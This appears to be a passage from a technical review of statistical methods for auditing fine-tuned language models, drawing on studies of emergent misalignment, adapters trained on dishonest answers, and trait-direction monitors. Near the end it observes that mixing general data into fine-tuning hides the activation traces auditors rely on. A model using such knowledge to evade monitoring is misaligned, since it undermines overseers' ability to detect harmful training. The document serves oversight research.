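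The hard part is deciding which fine-tunes are benign. Harmless training data doesn't guarantee a benign fine-tune, since Qi and colleagues found that training on ordinary Alpaca examples weakened refusals. Each fine-tune in the set would so need its own safety evaluation. These evaluations take a lot of resources, but the tester could reuse the set for every later checkpoint.

The set of benign fine-tunes would probably also have to be large. If two values of a single "Yes" rate are harmless, any value between them is plausibly harmless too. Text can change in many more ways, so a new benign fine-tune could easily be far from all those in the set. But each fine-tune added to the set reduces the test's power.

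A harmful checkpoint could also pass because it writes much like one of the benign fine-tunes. The most useful benign fine-tune to include would be a matched control, because most of its distance from the suspect checkpoint would come from the suspect content.

### Dividing a change into aspects

Arnold and Lörch's approach builds on a distance between output distributions that Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, used to find abrupt changes in behaviour. If P(x) and Q(x) are the probabilities that two models give to a reply x, the distance is

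D = ½ Σ (P(x) − Q(x))² / (P(x) + Q(x))

where the sum runs over all possible replies. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no replies in common. Arnold and colleagues estimate it by sampling replies and computing their probabilities under both models, so they need access to token probabilities.

To find out when a model changed during training, Arnold and colleagues pool several checkpoints before a given point, pool the same number after it, and compute D between the two pools. A peak in D marks a transition. Pooling mattered for Pythia, a family of models whose developers published checkpoints from throughout training. When Arnold and colleagues compared single neighbouring checkpoints on very short prompts, D had peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. At each peak, one checkpoint behaved oddly and the next, 1,000 steps later, was almost back to normal. A two-sample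 test on the odd checkpoint would detect a real but short-lived difference. With six checkpoints in each pool, the main peak remaining after the start of training was the one near step 80,000.

A large distance can also have a trivial cause. When the whole prompt was a number, the Pythia models' replies changed abruptly between the prompts 2020 and 2021. Arnold and colleagues suspect the tokenizer, which encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token and those from 2021 onward as two.

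Arnold and Lörch applied a distance of this kind to fine-tuning that causes emergent misalignment. They described one aspect of the replies to a judge model in plain English, and the judge rated each reply on it. They then computed the distance again using only the ratings and divided it by the distance between the full replies, which gives the share of the change that the aspect captures.

The share can't exceed 100%, because D satisfies the data processing inequality. Applying the same procedure, such as a judge's rating, to both sets of replies can't increase the distance between them. It can lose information, since a judge may give two different replies the same rating. An inconsistent judge loses more, which tends to make an aspect's share look smaller than it is.

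The shares of different aspects need not add up to 100%. In the invented cases below, replies differ only in whether they are harmful and whether they are short.

| Change in the replies | Share for harm | Share for length | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful replies rise from 10% to 40%; all harmful replies are short and all others long | 100% | 100% | 200% |
| Harmful replies rise from 10% to 30%; independently, short replies rise from 20% to 60% | 29.4% | 78.3% | 107.7% |
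| At first, half are harmful and short, half harmless and long; later, half are harmful and long, half harmless and short | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the top row, harm and length change together, so either one alone captures the entire change. In the bottom row, half of the replies are still harmful and half are still short, but harm and length are combined in new ways. Alignment can therefore account for more than 20% of the change even when verbosity has a share of 80%.

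An aspect's share of the total distance does not measure how serious a change is. If harmful replies double from 5% to 10%, the distance between the harm ratings is only 0.009. Small differences in wording accumulate over a long reply and can bring the distance between the full texts close to 1. The doubling of harm would then account for less than 1% of the total, and a tester who ranked aspects by their shares would put harm near the bottom.

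The share also depends on when the tester compares the checkpoints, because different aspects can change at different times. *Emergent Misalignment* scored Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at every checkpoint during fine-tuning and found that, on medical data, hallucination rose early, before malicious behaviour. Arnold and Lörch found that the behavioural transition came later in training than the peak in the gradient norm, a measure of how strongly the training data is pushing the weights to change. A developer who timed the comparison by that peak could therefore test before most of the behavioural change had happened.

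### Response length as a confounder

Length is particularly troublesome because it often changes along with the content of the training data. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *An Emergent Mirage* when they tried to misalign a model, repair it and misalign it again. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct in alternating phases on risky and safe answers to the same 6,000 financial questions. At regular intervals, they sampled 50 replies to each of eight harmless questions. They counted a reply as misaligned if a judge model scored it below 30 out of 100 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

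Rao and colleagues conclude that a difference in answer length largely explained the model's apparent rapid realignment. Misalignment rose sharply in the risky phase, about 40 safe examples were enough to reverse it, and a second risky phase failed to bring it back. However, the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers shortened them to similar lengths, the second risky phase did misalign the model again. They saw similar trends with medical advice, but they used only one base model and eight questions, so the size of the effect elsewhere is uncertain.

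A change in length alone is enough to make a two-sample test on text reject the null hypothesis. Switching to a behaviour score doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In this experiment, the judge rated alignment, not length, but the length of the training answers still affected the results. A developer who compares fine-tunes on safe and unsafe data should therefore match the lengths of the training answers before attributing a difference to their content.

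An auditor usually can't control the training data, but can limit the comparison to replies of similar length. This adjustment could hide part of the harm, because refusals tend to be short and a model that stops refusing will probably write longer replies. It is safer to report the comparison both with and without the adjustment.

Rao and colleagues also looked for internal signs of the transition. The direction in which the LoRA weights were moving changed sharply around step 200, as they expected from earlier work, but misaligned replies did not rise at the same time. In later phases, the direction fluctuated regardless of whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. These results give little support for using such a change in direction as a substitute for testing behaviour. The choice of prompts also mattered. The misalignment was evident on harmless questions, but StrongREJECT,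 a benchmark of harmful requests, showed no strong sign of it.

### Showing that a difference is too small to matter

Developers often want to show that an update changed nothing important. Failing to reject equality doesn't show this, because the sample may have been too small or too variable to reveal a difference (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, 2026).

More data can't prove that the difference is exactly zero either. As *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, no statistical procedure can do that short of measuring the entire population. What a tester can show is that the difference is smaller than some amount δ that would matter. This is equivalence testing, and the usual method is two one-sided tests, or TOST, which *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* (2026) traces to work by Schuirmann in the 1980s. If μ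 is the true difference, the tester tests two null hypotheses:

- μ ≤ −δ, meaning that the new checkpoint's value is lower by at least δ
- μ ≥ δ, meaning that it is higher by at least δ

If both tests reject at the 5% level, the tester declares the checkpoints equivalent within δ. The tester doesn't need to correct for running two tests, because μ can't be at both extremes at once. The tester can instead calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference and check that it lies entirely between −δ and δ. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% on its own side.

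Suppose that 5.0% of the reference model's replies and 5.5% of the new checkpoint's replies are harmful, and that δ is 2 percentage points. The verdict depends on the number of replies:

| Replies per model | 90% interval for the difference, in points | Equality rejected at 5%? | Equivalent within 2 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −1.1 to 2.1 | No | Not shown |
| 4,000 | −0.3 to 1.3 | No | Yes |
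| 40,000 | 0.2 to 0.8 | Yes | Yes |

The developer can claim neither a difference nor equivalence with 1,000 replies, but can claim both with 40,000, since a difference can be real and still too small to matter. If both true rates are 5%, showing equivalence within 2 percentage points with 80% power takes about 2,000 replies per model, and showing it within 1 point takes about 8,100.

This standard is demanding, as an experiment on judge models shows. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 language models, including five pairs of older and newer versions, grade 977 Brazilian exam essays three times each. Before collecting data, he set an equivalence bound of ±0.02 for the change in agreement with human graders, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, and none of the five updates passed the equivalence test.

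In one of the failures, the update from Llama 3.3 to Llama 4, the 90% interval ran from −0.013 to +0.030. The data can't establish equivalence because the interval includes changes larger than 0.02, though a conventional report might have said that the update made no significant difference because it also includes zero. In another, the update from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, the interval ran from −0.021 to −0.001. This is evidence of a real but probably small fall in agreement, and the update missed the equivalence bound by 0.001.

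The same experiment shows that grades from judge models can shift between versions, as Perspective's toxicity scores did. Between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, the average grade for the same essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. When both versions of a judge graded the same 20 essays, Sunkavalli could detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, of 19 points, required about 100 essays.

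The result of an equivalence test depends heavily on δ. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) compared language models that differ in how they route tokens among specialised sub-networks. With δ set to a 0.02 difference in loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), 5 of 10 pairs were equivalent. With δ set to 0.03, all 10 were. Two training runs of the same design with different random seeds also differed significantly in loss, by 0.013.

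Because of this sensitivity, Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, recommends fixing the bounds in advance, based on the smallest effect of interest. In medicine, for example, *Making 'null effects' informative* cites a bound of 9 mm for back pain on a 100 mm scale, the point at which patients say they feel "slightly better" instead of "equal". The tolerances in the toxicity audits had no comparable basis.

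If nobody set a bound beforehand, the tester can still report the narrowest one the data would have satisfied. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) does this, but treats the result only as ruling out larger effects, not as showing equivalence. A smaller estimate can be weaker evidence that the true difference is small. In that paper, one comparison of 55 cases gave a difference of 0.214 standard deviations and ruled out anything beyond 0.344, while another, of 33 cases, gave 0.082 but couldn't rule out effects up to 0.427.

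Zhou and colleagues' verdict of "negligible" also comes from an equivalence test, carried out by betting. *Equivalence testing with data-dependent and post-hoc equivalence margins* describes a related version that measures the evidence against each of the two null hypotheses separately and uses the weaker evidence.

### Equal averages and different answers

Two checkpoints can be equivalent on average and still answer many questions differently. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) tested two pairs of models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge, asking each question ten times. Average accuracy rose by 1.6 percentage points from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3. He then analysed individual questions with a method from clinical psychology that identifies which patients have changed by more than measurement error can explain.

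By this criterion, 21% of the questions changed for Llama and 28% for Qwen. The changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out. For Qwen, accuracy rose on 15.3% of the questions and fell on 12.7%. On average, Qwen 3 did better than its predecessor in physics, economics and psychology but worse in law, so a lawyer who upgraded because of the higher overall average might have got worse answers to legal questions.

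The figure for Llama is probably too high. The method uses one estimate of measurement error for all questions, so for Llama a change of two correct answers out of ten counted as reliable. If a model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, two sets of ten answers from that same model will differ by at least two about half the time. The evidence for Qwen is stronger because the median change among questions that met the criterion was nine answers out of ten, which is far beyond chance.

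Asking each question only once can miss many of these changes. When Cacioli compared the Llama models using one answer per question from each model at temperature 0, 179 of the 425 questions that had reliably changed (42%) showed no change.

In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) tested whether the distance between two models' outputs can identify the questions on which an update has made things worse. They studied five updates of open-weight models. On MMLU-Pro, the new versions wrongly answered 25% to 29% of the questions that the old versions had answered correctly, even when the update raised average accuracy by 14 points.

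Among the questions that the old version had answered correctly, the distance between the probabilities that the old and new versions gave to each question's answer options identified the new errors almost perfectly, with an AUC between 0.94 and 1.00. A high AUC is to be expected here, because a large shift in the probabilities usually changes the answer, and any change from a correct answer is an error.

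Over all the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.67 and 0.77. A large distance could also mean that the new version had corrected an old error or replaced one wrong answer with another. The distance measures how far the answer has moved, and it predicts harm well only when the old answer is known to be right. Auditors who measure the distance between two checkpoints' replies to open-ended prompts usually don't know which of the old replies were acceptable.

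Tasks that require longer answers were harder still. On MBPP, a set of programming problems, Sheng and Lu measured how much the update had raised the probability of the new version's answer. Over all the problems, the AUC was between 0.51 and 0.72, depending on the update. No measure was best for every task and update, and combining several rarely improved on the best single one.

They also tried using these measures to send the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old version. In the three cases they report in detail, accuracy changed by −0.3, 0 and +1.8 percentage points, even though they had chosen the measure for each case after seeing the results. The new version would have answered some of these questions correctly, and those losses offset the gains.

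Access to the models' internals did not help much in predicting new errors. For three of the updates, Sheng and Lu could measure the angle between the two versions' last-layer activations. This angle predicted new errors on MMLU-Pro less well than the distance between the answer probabilities did, with an AUC of only 0.53 to 0.62 over all the questions.

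## Separating two fine-tunes by their activations

Sheng and Lu reduced each pair of activations to a single angle, which discards most of what the vectors contain. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) kept the full vectors and trained classifiers on them to tell models fine-tuned on correct answers from models fine-tuned on incorrect ones. The classifiers were almost perfect at this, and also at telling apart fine-tunes that had nothing to do with honesty.

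### The classifier two-sample test

A classifier can serve as a two-sample test, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, worked out the statistics. The tester doesn't have to choose a kernel, because the classifier learns from the data which features differ:

1. Label the reference model's activations 0 and the new checkpoint's 1.
2. Shuffle them and split them into two parts, for example two halves.
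3. Train a classifier on one part to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the other part, which it has not seen.
5. Reject the null hypothesis if the accuracy is further above 50% than guessing would explain.

If P = Q, the labels are arbitrary, so the number of correct answers among m held-out examples behaves like the number of heads in m coin tosses. With 200 held-out examples, the 5% threshold is an accuracy of about 56%. If the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + ε, the power at that level is approximately

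Φ( (ε√m − 0.82) / √(¼ − ε²) )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. With 200 held-out examples, a classifier that is right 60% of the time leads to a rejection in 89% of tests, and one that is right 55% of the time in only 41%. Moving examples from the held-out part to the training part may raise ε, but it lowers m. If the test doesn't reject, the classifier may simply have been too weak to find the difference.

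The coin-toss calculation assumes that the held-out examples are new to the classifier. If the same vector appears in both the training and held-out sets, the classifier can score well by memorising it.

### Models trained on right and wrong answers

Zolfaghari trained two LoRA adapters (small added matrices) for each of five models with 1.4 to 9 billion parameters. The "honest" adapter learned correct answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The "dishonest" one learned plausible but incorrect answers. Each adapter had at most 800 training examples, and the other training settings were the same for both.

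Zolfaghari then ran texts through the two variants, averaged each text's activations over its tokens, and trained a logistic regression at every layer to identify the variant. In four of the five models, the AUC reached 1.000 by the third layer. The fifth, Pythia-1.4B, reached 0.9997 at layer 23. These scores come from cross-validation rather than a formal test, but they are so high that any reasonable test would reject the hypothesis that the two variants' activations have the same distribution. The classifiers also worked on MMLU, a set of exam questions they had not been trained on, with AUCs of at least 0.993 for four models and 0.913 for Pythia.

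Some of this separation comes from the texts rather than the training. When Zolfaghari applied the same procedure to the original models, before any fine-tuning, the best AUCs were between 0.72 and 0.84. A single model produces the same activations for the same text, so the honest and dishonest samples must have contained different text, presumably the correct and incorrect answers. Running both variants on the same text would have removed this difference.

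### Adapters unrelated to honesty

The most informative part of the study is a control in which Zolfaghari trained two more adapters for each model on random subsets of data unrelated to the honest/dishonest distinction, then trained classifiers to tell those two adapters apart.

| Model | Honest vs dishonest, best layer | Two unrelated adapters, layer 1 | Original model, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
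| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.805 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.000 | 0.994 | 0.819 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.838 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.720–0.746 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.9997 | 1.000 | 0.725 |

This method therefore gives an AUC near 1 for two adapters whatever they learned, so such a score is not evidence that the classifier has found dishonesty. The first version of the control was flawed because short or formulaic replies produced identical averaged vectors, some of which appeared in both the training and held-out sets. The figures in the table come from a corrected split that keeps duplicates in the same set.

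Zolfaghari argues that the honesty signal is nevertheless largely separate from this general fingerprint, because the two directions have a low average cosine similarity (0 for perpendicular directions, 1 for parallel ones). For Llama it was 0.038, which is small but about three times the average absolute cosine of two random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions (about 0.012). Removing the fingerprint direction also made the honesty classifiers less confident, raising their log-loss (a penalty for confident errors) by 4% to 23%.

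Zolfaghari ran two further experiments to try to show that the direction is related to honesty. In the first, Zolfaghari reworded 106 held-out questions by swapping words, changing the sentence structure, or translating them into another language and back. The AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, close to chance. Zolfaghari concludes that the direction depends heavily on the surface wording of the questions. This conclusion is hard to reconcile with the success on MMLU, whose questions differ from TruthfulQA's far more than a paraphrase does. The original computing environment was lost, so the adapters in the paraphrase experiment may have had different training settings, which could explain some of the fall.

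The second experiment, activation steering, adds a direction to a model's activations while it writes, to see whether the replies change. If the direction controlled honesty, adding it should produce more incorrect answers and subtracting it fewer. With Llama, 53% of 60 answers were incorrect without steering, 80% with the direction added and 78% with it subtracted. Many of the steered replies that Zolfaghari inspected were a single word or fragment repeated dozens of times, so the scores are weak evidence about whether the direction controls honesty.

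The strength of the intervention probably explains this. Zolfaghari measured it in multiples of the average length of an activation, which was about 31 at Llama's first layer. The signal separating the honest and dishonest variants at that layer had a length of about 0.05, so even the weakest steering shifted the activations by about 600 times the length of that signal.

### Why almost any two fine-tunes separate

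The classifier reached an AUC of 1.000 although the shift was only 0.05 in a vector of length 31, or less than 0.2%. How easily a classifier can separate fine-tunes depends on the size of the shift relative to the natural variation in the same direction. If activations vary from text to text with a standard deviation of 0.01 along some direction, and one adapter shifts them by 0.05, the two sets lie five standard deviations apart. The AUC is then 0.9998, however large the activations are in other directions. With thousands of dimensions, there are many directions with this little variation, and a classifier needs such a shift along only one of them to separate the fine-tunes.

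Testing whether P = Q is of little use here. The developer who trained the two adapters already knows that their weights differ, and a single prompt can show it, because activations on a fixed prompt vary only by numerical noise. Chance still enters through the choice of prompts and through the training run, where a random seed sets the adapter's starting values and the order of the data.

### The training run as the unit of replication

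Adding prompts reduces uncertainty about one particular pair of adapters, but not about what would happen if someone trained the pair again. *The MultiBERTs* (Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes claims about an artifact, meaning one trained model, from claims about the procedure that produced it. "This adapter differs from that one" is a claim about artifacts, while "training on incorrect answers leaves a recognisable trace" is a claim about a procedure. An experiment with thousands of prompts but one training run per condition has a sample size of one per condition for testing the claim about the procedure.

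Changing only the random seed can change a fine-tuned model's behaviour substantially. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* reports harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82 for five fine-tunes of a small Llama model that used the same dataset and differed only in seed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) found that, for LoRA fine-tunes of a 35-billion-parameter model, the variation between seeds exceeded the effect of every change to the data or training recipe. In *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025) trained three models from scratch on identical data with different seeds, and a classifier identified which model had written a text 46% of the time, compared with 33% by chance.

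A few runs per condition may not be enough. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) points out that with three runs in each of two conditions, an exact two-sided rank test cannot give a p-value below 0.10, the same minimum as a permutation test on three replies per model. With four runs in each condition, the minimum falls to 0.029.

Sellam and colleagues propose the Multi-Bootstrap to account for both sources of chance. It repeatedly resamples the runs and the test questions, with replacement, and recomputes the average score each time. The spread of these averages measures the uncertainty about the procedure. If each changed model has a counterpart that started from the same checkpoint, the method resamples the two together, which usually narrows the interval.

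Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, treated the training run as the unit. He trained 36 adapters for one small model, two on each of 18 datasets in five domains, such as medicine, code and mathematics. All the models then read the same 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." Each run became one data point, summarised by 78 numbers about its activations. What the classifier could identify depended on what Rane held out:

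| Study | Held out from training | What success shows | Result from activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zolfaghari | Questions | The two adapters differ | AUC of about 1.00 |
| Rane | A second run on each dataset | Runs on one dataset resemble each other | 100% correct (chance 5.6%) |
| Rane | Whole datasets | Datasets from one domain leave similar traces | 61% correct (chance 20%) |

Only the last of these results supports a claim about a kind of training data, and it is by far the weakest, with a 95% interval from 42% to 81% when Rane resampled whole datasets. The classifier often confused medical and creative-writing adapters. To claim that activations reveal training on dishonest answers, a researcher would similarly need several honest and several dishonest datasets, and would have to test the classifier on datasets left out of its training.

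Activations had no advantage over text in this experiment. A classifier that used only the models' replies to the 200 prompts identified the domain of an unseen dataset 64% of the time.

### Layer, token position and pairing

A text of 100 tokens passing through a 32-layer model produces at least 3,200 activation vectors, so the tester has to choose which to compare. Trying every layer and reporting the best one makes a high score by chance more likely. The tester should fix the layer beforehand, or choose it on one set of prompts and test it on another.

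Averaging activations over tokens gives one vector per text, whatever its length, but dilutes a change that appears at only a few positions. Using only the last token's activations avoids this dilution but makes the result depend on what that token is. Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) tested both averaged and single-token activations for language models in *ReSi*, a benchmark of ways to compare networks. They also found that two measures differing only in how they rescale activations could give very different results.

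Pairing, or giving both models the same texts, can help far more with activations than with behaviour scores. Suppose that activations vary between texts with a standard deviation of 1 along some direction fixed in advance, and that fine-tuning shifts them by 0.1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Detecting the shift 80% of the time at the 5% level takes about 1,570 texts per model if the models get different texts, but only six if they get the same ones. All six differences would have the same sign 87% of the time, which gives a two-sided p-value of 2/64, or 0.031, in a sign test. Pairing also avoids the problem in Zolfaghari's main experiment, where the texts differed as well as the models.

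The number of dimensions matters too. Tests based on the maximum mean discrepancy have a reputation for working well in high dimensions. Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*, attribute this reputation partly to a confusion between estimating the discrepancy and testing whether it is zero. As the dimension increases, the discrepancy itself can shrink, even though the error in estimating it doesn't grow.

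Reddi and colleagues' simplest case compares two normal distributions whose means are one unit apart in a single coordinate, then adds coordinates in which the distributions are identical. The information separating the distributions (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) stays constant, which they consider a fair basis for comparing dimensions. Some earlier experiments shifted every coordinate, so each added dimension brought new evidence and the test's power seemed to hold up. With the divergence held constant, power fell with dimension for every kernel width they tried. For a Gaussian kernel of the usual width, the squared discrepancy falls from about 0.026 in 10 dimensions to 0.00007 in 4,096. It falls roughly in proportion to 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions, while its random fluctuations fall only in proportion to 1/√d.

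A real fine-tune may shift many coordinates at once, so the loss may be less severe. But a tester with a few hundred prompts and several thousand dimensions would still benefit from reducing the dimensions first, for example by measuring the shift along a direction chosen in advance for its connection with a trait.

### Whether distances between activations track behaviour

Researchers also use distances between activations to judge how similar two networks are. A useful distance should respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) and ignore those that don't (specificity). Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested three common measures against both requirements:

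- Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares which inputs have similar activations in each network.
- Projection-weighted canonical correlation analysis (PWCCA) looks for combinations of neurons in one network that correlate with combinations in the other.
- The Procrustes distance rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the mismatch that remains.

PWCCA lacked specificity. When two BERT models (an early type of language model) differed only in random seed, the PWCCA distance between their seventh layers was greater than the distance between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model. The other two measures did better.

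To test sensitivity, Ding and colleagues deleted principal components, the directions along which the activations vary, starting with those that account for the least variation. They counted the damage as detectable once the distance from the intact activations exceeded the usual distance between models trained with different seeds. They also measured how accurately a simple classifier could predict a sentence's sentiment from the remaining components. Its accuracy was 80% before any deletions, and guessing would give 50%.

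| Measure | Components deleted before the damage was detectable | Sentiment accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | about 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA missed nearly all of the damage because the largest components dominate its score. An auditor who relied on CKA could therefore overlook a serious loss of ability if the loss was confined to the smaller components.

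Ding and colleagues also tested whether larger distances go with larger differences in behaviour, using 100 fine-tunes of one BERT model that differed only in the seed. On sentences designed to defeat a superficial reading strategy, the models' accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. Each model's distance from the most accurate one, calculated from activations on ordinary sentences, had a rank correlation of 0.46 to 0.57 with the difference in accuracy. This is encouraging for auditors, because the distances reflected differences in behaviour on inputs that weren't used to calculate them. But for models that also differed in their pre-training seed, the correlation with accuracy on a test of numerical reasoning was only 0.03 to 0.12, and for most layers it was indistinguishable from zero.

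No measure has been clearly best in later benchmarks. Klabunde and colleagues compared 24 measures on six tests. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. In one language experiment, with BERT models classifying film reviews, CKA correlated with how much two models' outputs differed (0.48) but not with how much their accuracy differed (−0.06). *From Layers to Networks* (2026), which tests newer measures on the same benchmark, still describes their performance as "very task-dependent".

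### Reading the subject of a fine-tune

A distance measures only the size of the difference between two activations, but the direction of that difference can also reveal what the training was about. *Delta Activations* (2025) reports that the shifts in fine-tuned models' activations from their common base model cluster by training domain. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) recovered the subject of the training in words, without training a classifier on other fine-tunes.

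They ran a model and its fine-tuned version on 10,000 ordinary web texts, took the difference between their middle-layer activations, and averaged it at each of the first five tokens. They interpreted the resulting vectors in two ways. First, they inserted a vector into a prompt that makes the model name related tokens. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these included "stocks", "investments" and "high". Second, they steered the fine-tuned model by adding a vector to its activations. When asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist, the steered model wrote about tripling the risk to make returns. Unlike Zolfaghari, they searched for the greatest steering strength at which the text remained coherent.

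To avoid relying on their own interpretation, they gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and asked it to work out the purpose of 33 narrow fine-tunes, including models with false facts implanted and models with emergent misalignment. With the activation results and up to five prompts to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. With the activation results alone, it identified 82%. An agent with 50 prompts but no activation results identified 39%.

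This is much more informative than merely detecting a change, and an auditor could use it to decide which behaviours to evaluate. But the subject of the training doesn't establish its effect, since "stocks" and "investments" would presumably also appear after training on sound financial advice. The activation results alone revealed bad training data or abnormal behaviour in only three of the six models with emergent misalignment.

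The traces also depend on how narrow the training was. Minder and colleagues suspect a form of overfitting in which the model always encodes the shared subject of its training data, even on unrelated text. When they removed the shift, the models predicted their fine-tuning data less well, and two of the three models tested became better at predicting ordinary web text. Adding one web text for every ten fine-tuning examples weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of both, the agents could no longer reliably name even the topic, although some models retained most of the false facts. Broad training on chat data left little or no trace. A company that mixes general data into its fine-tuning for ordinary reasons would therefore hide most of the evidence.

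## Measuring activation drift along safety-related directions

The activation differences that Minder and colleagues studied revealed the subject of a fine-tune, but usually not whether it had made the model worse. Before training begins, a tester who cares about particular traits can instead choose directions that represent those traits, then measure how far each checkpoint moves along them. *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) did this with seven directions and used the measurements to predict the rate of emergent misalignment. The predictions were accurate on new datasets but often failed when the training conditions changed.

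### From persona vectors to trait directions

The method builds on persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that represents a personality trait, such as "evil". To find one, the tester prompts the model to show the trait and then to suppress it, and subtracts the second average activation from the first. According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), Chen and colleagues showed that these vectors predict the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produces. Adding the vector to a model's activations causes misalignment, and subtracting it suppresses misalignment.

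Nghiem and colleagues used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that embody it and five that contradict it. One harmlessness prompt is an instruction to refuse requests that could cause harm, and its opposite is an instruction to help with anything. They paired every prompt with the same 30 questions, such as "What happens after we die?", which gives 150 activations for each set of five prompts.

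They recorded each activation at the last input token, just before the reply begins, so the model doesn't have to write anything. If h̄⁺ and h̄⁻ are the two averages, the trait's direction is

d = (h̄⁺ − h̄⁻) / ‖h̄⁺ − h̄⁻‖

where the double bars denote a vector's length. They used one layer per model, at which adding the directions had a strong effect on the replies without making them incoherent. They extracted the directions only once, from the reference model, and then used them for every checkpoint.

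### Turning a checkpoint into a predicted misalignment rate

At each checkpoint, the tester runs 115 neutral prompts through the model and averages the activations at the last input token. The drift along a trait is the change in this average since the reference model, projected onto the trait's direction:

Δs = (h̄ₖ − h̄₀) · d

where h̄ₖ is the average at checkpoint k and h̄₀ the average for the reference model. Dividing by the length of h̄₀ makes different models comparable, since their typical activation lengths differ by a factor of about 80.

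Here is an invented example with two traits and activations of only three numbers. Suppose the average activation is (4, 7, 1) under the harmless system prompts and (1, 3, 1) under the opposite ones. The difference is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the harmlessness direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0). Let the power-seeking direction be (0, −0.6, 0.8), and let the reference model's average on the neutral prompts be (0, 6, 8), which has length 10. Two fine-tunes then move this average by the same distance, √3:

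| Checkpoint | Shift in average activation | Harmlessness | Power-seeking | Predicted misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−1, −1, 1) | −14% | +14% | 10.8% |
| B | (−1, −1, −1) | −14% | −2% | 2.8% |

For harmlessness, both shifts give 0.6 × (−1) + 0.8 × (−1) = −1.4, which is 14% of the reference length. The last column comes from a regressor, a formula fitted to earlier fine-tunes whose misalignment the tester has measured. This example uses an invented formula, 1 + 0.2 × (fall in harmlessness) + 0.5 × (rise in power-seeking), with all values in percentages. With a danger line of 6%, only checkpoint A triggers an alarm.

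Nghiem and colleagues tried three kinds of regressor, fitting each separately for each model. Their main results come from a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Each tree sorts checkpoints by whether particular trait measurements exceed certain thresholds. Unlike a weighted sum, a forest can represent a fall in harmlessness that affects the prediction only when honesty also falls.

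### Results on unseen datasets

The experiment used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Mistral, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2. Each LoRA run used 1,000 examples and produced 13 checkpoints, ten steps apart. The regressors were trained on 48 runs, which covered insecure code, bad medical advice, a mixture that included some compliance with harmful requests, and ordinary mathematics problems. They were tested on 36 runs, which covered risky financial advice, subtle misinformation and number sequences with negative associations.

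Nghiem and colleagues measured misalignment by asking each checkpoint 72 open-ended questions and having GPT-4o score the replies for alignment. They counted a checkpoint as dangerous if more than 6% of its usable replies scored below 30 out of 100, which means at least five replies when all 72 are usable. With 72 replies and a true rate of 6%, the standard error of the measured rate is 2.8 percentage points, so some checkpoints near the threshold probably have the wrong label.

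Of the 468 test checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The random forest missed four of them (1.8%) and raised false alarms on five of the 251 safe ones (2.0%). Its AUROC was 0.989. Resampling whole runs gave 95% intervals of 0.4% to 3.6% for misses and 0.4% to 4.4% for false alarms.

One easy dataset lowered the false alarm rate. The number sequences were meant to cause misalignment but didn't, and they changed the models very little. They accounted for 156 of the safe checkpoints and none of the false alarms. On the other two datasets, 5 of the 95 safe checkpoints (5.3%) triggered false alarms. All five came from runs that later crossed the 6% line, so a developer might not mind them.

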